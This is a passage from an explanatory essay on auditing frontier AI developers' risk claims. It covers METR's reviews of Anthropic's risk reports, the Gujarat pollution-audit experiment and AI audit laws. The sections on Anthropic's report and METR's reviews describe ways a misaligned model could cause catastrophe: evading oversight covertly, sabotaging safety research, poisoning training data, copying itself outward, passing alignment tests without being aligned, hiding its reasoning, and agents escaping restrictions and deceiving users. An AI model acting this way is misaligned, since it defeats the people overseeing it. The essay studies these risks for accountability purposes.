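The latest of these documents is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, which describes the situation on 15 July. Anthropic publishes a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition covers the dangers of models that act against their developer's intentions, AI that automates research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The strongest models it covers are Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

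The part on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each part,

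risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Anthropic makes eight claims to show that the total is small:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
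4. The expected harm from unnoticed context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment.
7. The eight listed routes to catastrophe are enough to consider.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Most of Anthropic's other claims depend on Claim 1, and the company acknowledges that many would fail if it were false. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but that is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have left signs.

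This makes the safeguards less independent than they look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, alignment tests miss a dangerous model 5% of the time, and monitoring fails to stop one equally often. If it is false, each fails half the time. Overall, each safeguard fails 9.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5), so a reader who treats them as unrelated would expect both to fail in 0.9% of cases. Both would actually fail in 2.7% of cases (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5²), three times as many.

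Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar objection to Claim 6. If a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing, Anthropic must be badly wrong about how its models work, and safeguards built on the same beliefs are less likely to help. Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7, because the eight routes mostly involve deliberate sabotage, whereas much of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what OpenAI's models were trying to do.

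Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating after the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz is inclined to say "medium" and points out that nobody has strictly defined these terms.

The document includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. One of Claude's concerns was that training might have taught the models to do well on Anthropic's alignment tests without making them better aligned. The criticism is fair, but a review by the company's own model is still a first-party check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of Anthropic's board, can request an external review of the report but had not done so when the report came out.

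### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic runs classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It introduced models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outlet considers this the most serious disclosure in the August report, though most press coverage led with the misalignment rating.

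Anthropic responded by revising an old rating as well as the current one. In February it had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August it changed that February rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a security perspective, describes this revision as quiet and retroactive.

The February rating came about nine months after the gap began. The people who wrote it presumably believed the filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to cover, and an outsider who checked only their reasoning would have believed it too. To find the gap, someone had to list every group of users and check where the filters were running, much as the lender's auditor compared refusals with reviews.

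None of METR's five reviews covers chemical or biological weapons, so the published outside reviews could not have caught this fault. Readers know about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

### Five reviews and their results

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the argument | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Very low | Agreed | Adequate overall, with three significant issues | Anthropic corrected its account of how it trained the models |
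| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak | Anthropic revised the report |
| May 2026: automated research | The report and some non-public material | Very low | Agreed | Inadequate | Anthropic planned a revised public version |
| October 2026: misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently | METR made small edits to its own review |
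| November 2026: automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low | Agreed | A warning threshold may already have been crossed | Readers learned that the private version was less certain |

Anthropic's power over METR's text has varied. In 2025 it reviewed the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, with an informal understanding that it would look only for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. In October 2026 it could have vetoed the whole review, but in November it could only redact non-public information.

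### The pilot review of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later place on itself. Their main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Two colleagues at Anthropic wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one.

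METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail a review that began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks. METR first listed the assumptions its conclusion would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. For example, METR assumed that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, that it could read the model's actual reasoning rather than a summary, and that the model had not been penalized for writing down thoughts about deception.

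Pressure on a model's written reasoning matters because a model that loses reward for admitting to a bad plan may learn to stop admitting it. Anthropic at first said it had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer was not necessarily dishonest, since Anthropic corrected it when asked for evidence.

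METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak confirmation, because one employee is unlikely to know about every part of the training. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

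METR graded 16 claims. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with the other 2, and found no fault serious enough to overturn a conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The published version lists 12, including 3 significant ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others.

Some of the remaining objections are about logic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out a complex plan. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model can be both capable and easy to trick. Anthropic also cited experiments in which its auditors had found flaws that researchers had planted in models. METR replied that those flaws were common and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

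METR disagreed mainly about the second claim. Anthropic reasoned that a model would need to think in writing to plan a deception, and that someone would notice the writing. METR thought a model might learn in training to conceal its aims by habit, without writing anything down. This possibility lowered METR's confidence slightly, but METR still thought Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to pose much risk.

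### An incident before the March review

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages missing from the public text. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis or experiments.

METR mainly doubted the alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better during them because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

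Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the January break-in it had overlooked until August involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test rather than in public use. But the weeks without known incidents were weaker evidence than they seemed, since nobody had looked for incidents in the testing where one had happened.

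Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first, which covers the report as METR first received it. This practice is useful because, if METR had published only the second review, readers would have seen fewer faults and could easily have concluded that Anthropic's own process had caught the others.

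### The May review and its survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

METR criticised the survey's size, wording and limited answer options. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

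The miscount probably made little difference to the result. Suppose 20 researchers are asked whether the model could do their job, and 19 say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company counts the blank as a no, it reports 20 out of 20 instead of 19 out of 19. This lowers the highest plausible share of researchers who would say yes only from 15% to 14%, by the formula the lender's auditor used for her sample. The small sample is a bigger problem, because even if all 20 people say no, one researcher in eight could still disagree. Still, the miscount suggests that nobody had compared the published tally with the answers before METR did.

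METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow. The company had focused on whether AI could take over research completely. But AI could considerably speed up the development of more powerful AI while people still do part of the work, and this could be dangerous too.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could.

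### Two reviews of the August report

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which much of the company's argument is about. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

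They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore probably have been too confident in the monitoring. The redactions in the 2025 pilot report had no such effect, and METR had called them reasonable.

Even the public version shows some weaknesses. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic's first set of monitors flags suspicious activity by its internal agents, and a second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly 185. People then read about 50 records a week. But in two of Anthropic's tests, the second stage also discarded most of the real problems.

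In November METR returned to automated research, this time with much more access. Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold that is reached when AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI assistance. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably but put the effect below that threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

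A manager would get quite different impressions from "below 2" and "1.97, give or take." Assuming, for illustration, a standard error of 0.3, an estimate of 1.97 would leave about a 46% chance that the true value exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't show how close the guess was to the threshold.

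METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. Anthropic is most worried about a scenario in which AI-driven research produces the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in computing power within a year.

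Anthropic has some evidence that its models were still well short of this. In one test, a model must find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. But Mythos 5 had scored only 50.3%, so the gap was closing quickly.

METR also published a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was working by October. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the comparison was with the previous year. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted the assessment heavily because the removed details "could accelerate other AI developers".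 According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Agreeing with a rating for other reasons

Readers can infer little about the quality of Anthropic's report from METR's agreement that the risk is low. In March and May, METR relied partly on events since Opus 4.6's release. In October 2025 and again a year later, it relied heavily on the models' limited capabilities.

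The reasons behind a rating matter because they determine how long it stays valid. Suppose the lender reports that its chatbot is unlikely to leak customer records because it trained the chatbot to protect privacy. An auditor finds that the training is poor, but that the chatbot has no access to customer records. She agrees that a leak is unlikely and rejects the lender's explanation. If the lender connects the chatbot to its records next year, a manager who remembers only that she agreed will expect the training to prevent leaks.

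In June METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model couldn't do. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed more time, tests and information to be confident. In October 2025 it had recommended that Anthropic develop harder tests for this purpose.

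Reviewers also have less and less evidence from public use. Opus 4.6 had been on the market for weeks by the time METR finished its review. Model 2 will never have a record of public use if Anthropic keeps it internal, so a reviewer would have to rely on the company's own logs. METR's broader access since October makes this kind of review more feasible.

The vague rating scale also makes agreement easier. Two people could both accept "low" even if one had a 1 in 1,000 chance in mind and the other 1 in 50. In its 2025 review, METR called the sabotage risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later, apparently without meaning any difference. Ten months later, the press treated a change from one to the other as news. An accountant would insist on criteria before giving an opinion on a claim that risk is "low". METR's specific objections, such as the miscounted answer and the pressure on the model's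 reasoning, are easier to interpret and more useful to Anthropic.

### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026 METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR used its access to the companies' internal models to find out what the agents could do and whether they would attempt harmful actions, rather than starting from any company's risk report.

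METR (2026) summarised the work in a later progress report. To measure the agents' ability, it combined its own tests with public information about what AI had achieved. It also considered what that information lacked, such as feats one would expect to hear about if the agents were more capable. One test, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks.

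For the second question, METR collected incidents and rated each on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user intended (for example, by breaking out of a restricted environment) and, separately, on how deceptive it had been. A single severity score would not distinguish an agent that openly ignores a limit from one that ignores it and hides the fact.

This approach can reveal problems that a company left out of its own report, because METR chose the questions. It is less useful for checking whether the company reasons well about its risks. It also covered only two months, which excludes Mythos 5, Model 2 and what the companies learned from the Hugging Face break-in.

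According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the August report that the new weaknesses METR's tester found in Anthropic's monitoring in March were all less severe than those the company already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because it means the monitors already had worse weaknesses.

### One reviewer, mostly one company

METR carried out all five document reviews, and all five concern Anthropic. Anthropic wasn't chosen at random, and a developer that expects a bad result is less likely to invite a reviewer or share its unredacted report. METR's agreement in all five reviews therefore doesn't indicate what it would find at other developers. Critics, including Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also question whether METR is independent enough of Anthropic.

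Nobody can say how accurate METR's verdicts are, either, because nobody knows the true risk. A year without a catastrophe provides little evidence. It would be 95% likely if the annual risk were 5%, and 99.9% likely if the risk were 0.1%, so by Bayes' rule it shifts the odds towards the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.05. Smaller errors are easier to confirm. For example, Anthropic accepted that its answer about training pressure had been wrong, and it changed its own February rating for weapons.

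There seems to be no comparable public record for companies that use AI but don't develop it. If outsiders review a lender's or an employer's internal AI compliance reports, the results generally stay private. The closest public example is the New York State comptroller's recheck of employers' bias audits, but those were published audits required by law, not internal reports to management.

An ordinary company's report should be easier to check than Anthropic's. The lender's auditor could show that "a person reviews every refusal" was false by comparing two lists, and within a year or two the lender will know how many of its borrowers defaulted. Few of the claims in a frontier developer's risk report can be checked against records or outcomes in this way.

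## When can an external audit itself be trusted?

Companies usually choose and pay their outside auditors, and can replace them the next year if they dislike the result. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors of factories, then measured the effect on the reports and on pollution.

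### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor each year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures the factory's pollution and files a report with the regulator. As written, the rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports risked losing their certificates.

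Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered audit reports unreliable. Some people told the researchers a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that hired their own auditors during the study paid about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, that was less than the estimated cost of three visits and laboratory analysis of the samples, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

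The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to new rules for two years:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
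- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings agreed with the agency's.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agency took unannounced readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against its readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. For particulate pollution, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true share was 59%. If those 7% were all real violations, then of every 93 plants with a clean report, 52 were over the limit. Before reading any report, the regulator could have put the chance that a plant complied at 41%, and a clean report would have raised that chance only to 44%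 (41 of 93).

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate figures. If readings followed a bell curve, that drop would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, improved most.

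Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A generous fee might therefore have achieved little without repeat measurements.

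### How far the result carries over

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers promoted the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, but official interest isn't evidence that the design works elsewhere.

Studies of credit ratings give some reason to think that the problem is more general. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded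 team that had issued them.

The Gujarat remedy also needed a pollutant that the agency could measure again and compare with a legal limit, enough auditors to assign at random, and a regulator that punished serious violations.

An ordinary company's AI systems could meet most of these conditions. A second auditor could compare the lender's 6,250 refusals with the same review records and get the same count, whereas a factory's smoke may have changed within two weeks. The state comptroller's staff did something similar when they rechecked New York employers' bias audits. Frontier developers are harder to fit into such a system because few evaluators can do the work and many of the important claims aren't measurements.

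The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the platform audits mentioned earlier, lets companies hire their own auditors. Under Article 37, each of the largest online platforms and search engines pays for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The fee must not depend on the result, and a firm must not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, and its auditors still falsified readings. Even when the fee doesn't depend on this year's opinion, the auditor hopes to be hired again next year.

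The Act does better on publication. The platform must publish the audit report, with confidential details removed if necessary. Unless the opinion is fully positive, it must also publish its response to the recommendations. Researchers can then ask why one auditor accepted a practice that another criticised. In Gujarat, the reports went to the factory and to a regulator that mostly gave them a token review.

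Even an independent audit can be useless if the law requires the auditor to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring law, whose scope seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

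American proposals differ in ways that affect auditors' independence. Some would create a market of "independent verification organisations" that certify AI models. If developers could choose freely among them, these organisations would compete for clients much as Gujarat's auditors did. Others would give the testing to a single body. Developers couldn't choose their tester, but if that body became too lenient, there would be no competing assessment to reveal it.

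### Can METR act as a check on Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators such as METR would verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at the client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

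Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND intended the money for METR from the start but concedes that this can't be proved.

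The remaining objections concern size and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end the arrangement if METR becomes too troublesome.

METR says it depends on donations, hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the relevant assessments.

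METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

METR's terms have improved a great deal since then. The approach to transparency it published on 14 October 2026 includes a right to tell readers about redactions, but does not entitle METR to stay at Anthropic if Anthropic wants it to leave.

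METR's published record suggests that it provides at least some check. Few of Gujarat's auditors would have criticised a client as openly as METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's arguments in May and again in October. Still, METR accepted Anthropic's rating every time. An evaluator reluctant to upset its friends might criticise their reasoning but accept their conclusion, and so would an honest one if the risk really was low. Someone else would have to examine the same evidence to tell the two apart.

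Auditors work from samples and don't need to match a company's headcount, so their small numbers are a weaker objection than they seem. But METR's six people inside Anthropic can pursue only a few questions at a time. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Gyges ranks Anthropic's power to end the arrangement as the least important objection, but the Gujarat experiment suggests it may deserve more weight. Duflo and colleagues prevented factories from dismissing their auditors, paid the auditors from another source and checked their work, and the same auditors reported more truthfully. Random assignment may also have separated some auditors from clients they knew, so the result doesn't show that personal ties are harmless.

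Those ties would be hard to remove. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff, because judging the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them. Such people will often have friends at the developers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be a fairly cheap way to find out which ties matter, though the firm would need authority to ask about employees' private lives.

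Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Payment could attract more evaluators, but payment from the developer would recreate Gujarat's old system. A possible takeover also creates a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests good motives, but another firm in its position might avoid publishing anything that could put off a buyer.

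### Is it too early to speak of auditing?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) questions whether anyone can audit AI companies' most important claims. Her main concern is the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general and imprecise for an outsider to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

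There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. Unlike a pollution auditor, who can compare a reading with a legal limit, an evaluator who reads that a risk is "low" has no agreed way to measure the risk and no agreed limit for it.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The table applies Cotra's objection to some claims that a frontier developer might make.

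| Claim | What an auditor could establish now | What people could still only argue about |
|---|---|---|
| "Our biological-weapons filters cover all our traffic" | Whether the filters run for every group of users | Whether a skilled attacker could get around them |
| "We didn't reward the model for its private reasoning" | Whether the training records show such rewards | How much any rewards changed what the model writes |
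| "The model scored below our danger threshold" | The score, the version and the number of attempts | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| "Our monitors catch 90% of known reward hacks" | The detection rate on a fixed set of examples | The rate for hacks nobody has noticed |
| "The risk of catastrophe is low" | Whether staff did the tests the report describes | Whether those tests justify the conclusion |

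An auditor could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters without any advance in alignment science. Claims like this one can already be audited, and developers could make many more of them. But a company could collect favourable opinions on the middle column and then advertise itself as "audited", and customers would assume the audit covered the right-hand column too.

Cotra wants outside evaluators to behave more like scientists. They would propose hypotheses about the risk, test them creatively, and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

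If METR publishes its evidence, a reader who distrusts METR can still check how it reached its conclusion, which partly answers Gyges. She would only have to trust that METR hadn't made up the evidence. Cotra thinks METR got fairly close to this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, although it didn't publish its prompts or code.

Brundage and colleagues are less optimistic about publication. They argue that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so someone has to examine them on the public's behalf. METR's work this year supports both positions. In its Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions. In November, when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence about the pace of its research, METR reported that some redactions were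 hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed.

METR's friendships and funding matter much more when readers can see only its conclusion, because they then have to decide how far to trust METR. If readers can see the evidence, they can correct for an evaluator's bias.

### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

Wherever possible, someone other than the company should choose the auditor. The regional bank does this by hiring its own auditor to check the lender's claims. A city could assign bias auditors to employers from an approved list. Random assignment would be harder for frontier developers, because there may be only a handful of qualified evaluators and each may have a conflict of interest. An independent body could choose among those without a serious conflict, and the developer could object to a particular person for a stated reason, such as security. Brundage and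 colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

A common fund could pay the auditors, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Free tokens need similar treatment. If every developer had to give the same testing allowance to every approved evaluator, METR wouldn't risk losing the tokens by publishing a harsh review. A fund would still need a secure source of income, or its largest contributor could threaten to leave.

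Rotating auditors probably helps less than its supporters hope. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making listed companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reforms didn't require it. Gujarat did require it, and many auditors still falsified readings, perhaps because the next client would want the same favour. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new team has to learn the company's systems. Replacing a third of the team each year would bring in fresh eyes while losing less of that knowledge. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, though in such a small field these would keep out some of the best candidates.

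Legal liability suits some findings better than others. Suppose an auditor signs the lender's claim that "a person reviews every refusal" without comparing the two lists. A bank that loses money because of her opinion has a reasonable complaint, since any competent auditor would have compared them. It would be unfair to hold an evaluator liable in the same way for a best guess about catastrophic risk that turned out to be wrong. If she could lose everything over an honest judgement, she would probably refuse to give one. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established good practice.

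The contract should also set the publication terms, before anyone knows the result. Then, if the company ended the audit early, the auditor could publish that fact and list what she had requested but not received.

Finally, somebody has to recheck the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would need to be able to repeat the audits it checks. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

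Gujarat's 20% checking rate worked partly because each auditor had several clients. An auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten plants had about an 11% chance that none of them would be checked (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If an evaluator reviews one developer once a year, the same rate would leave her work unchecked in four years out of five.

It would be better to recheck part of every review. Suppose an evaluator approved 16 claims, 4 of them weak, and a second team with the same access rechecked 4 of the 16 at random. The second team would have about a 73% chance of picking at least one weak claim. If only one claim was weak, the chance would fall to 25%, so the second team should also recheck the claims on which the overall conclusion depends most. The evaluator should know that a recheck is coming, but not which claims will be picked at random.

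## When does the law accept self-declaration, and when does it demand an outside audit?

Gujarat's regulator could change who chose the factories' auditors because state rules already required audits. Most AI laws instead let a company check its own system or publish its own account of the risks, and require an outside check only in particular cases. A New York City law does require outside audits, but only for hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them only for the largest online platforms and search engines.

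The table shows where the other main rules stood on 7 December 2026.

| Rule | Who checks the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The company itself | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | The company itself, in published reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company itself, in published reports | Enacted; in force from January 2027 |
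| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and products | An approved outside body | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | An auditor the company hires each year | Enacted; in force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to; the laws regulate auditors | Enacted; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
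| Virginia's SB 384 | Nobody has to; officials study the idea | Enacted |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December 2026 |
| Federal bills and drafts | Licensed private bodies or government evaluators | Proposed |
| California's ASSURE Act | Evaluators the state assigns | Proposed |

### The EU's internal-control route

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. If the lender began offering loans in Germany, version 7 would be high-risk, and the lender would be its "provider" because it built the system.

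For most high-risk systems, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It then checks that staff designed and monitor the system as the documentation describes. If these checks pass, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to see the evidence first.

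Such a self-declaration is still worth more than "compliant" in a quarterly report. The law sets the criteria and the contents of the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years and show to national authorities on request. The provider also takes responsibility for the claim by signing it. But the lender could complete every step honestly and still miss the bias against applicants born abroad, because the people examining the evidence would be the same people who had considered only sex and age.

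Providers can also partly decide whether the rules apply to them. In the EU, a provider can claim an exception for a system in a listed area by documenting why it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. New York employers similarly decide whether their hiring tools are covered. The EU's exception is narrower because it never applies to systems that profile people, such as those used for credit scoring.

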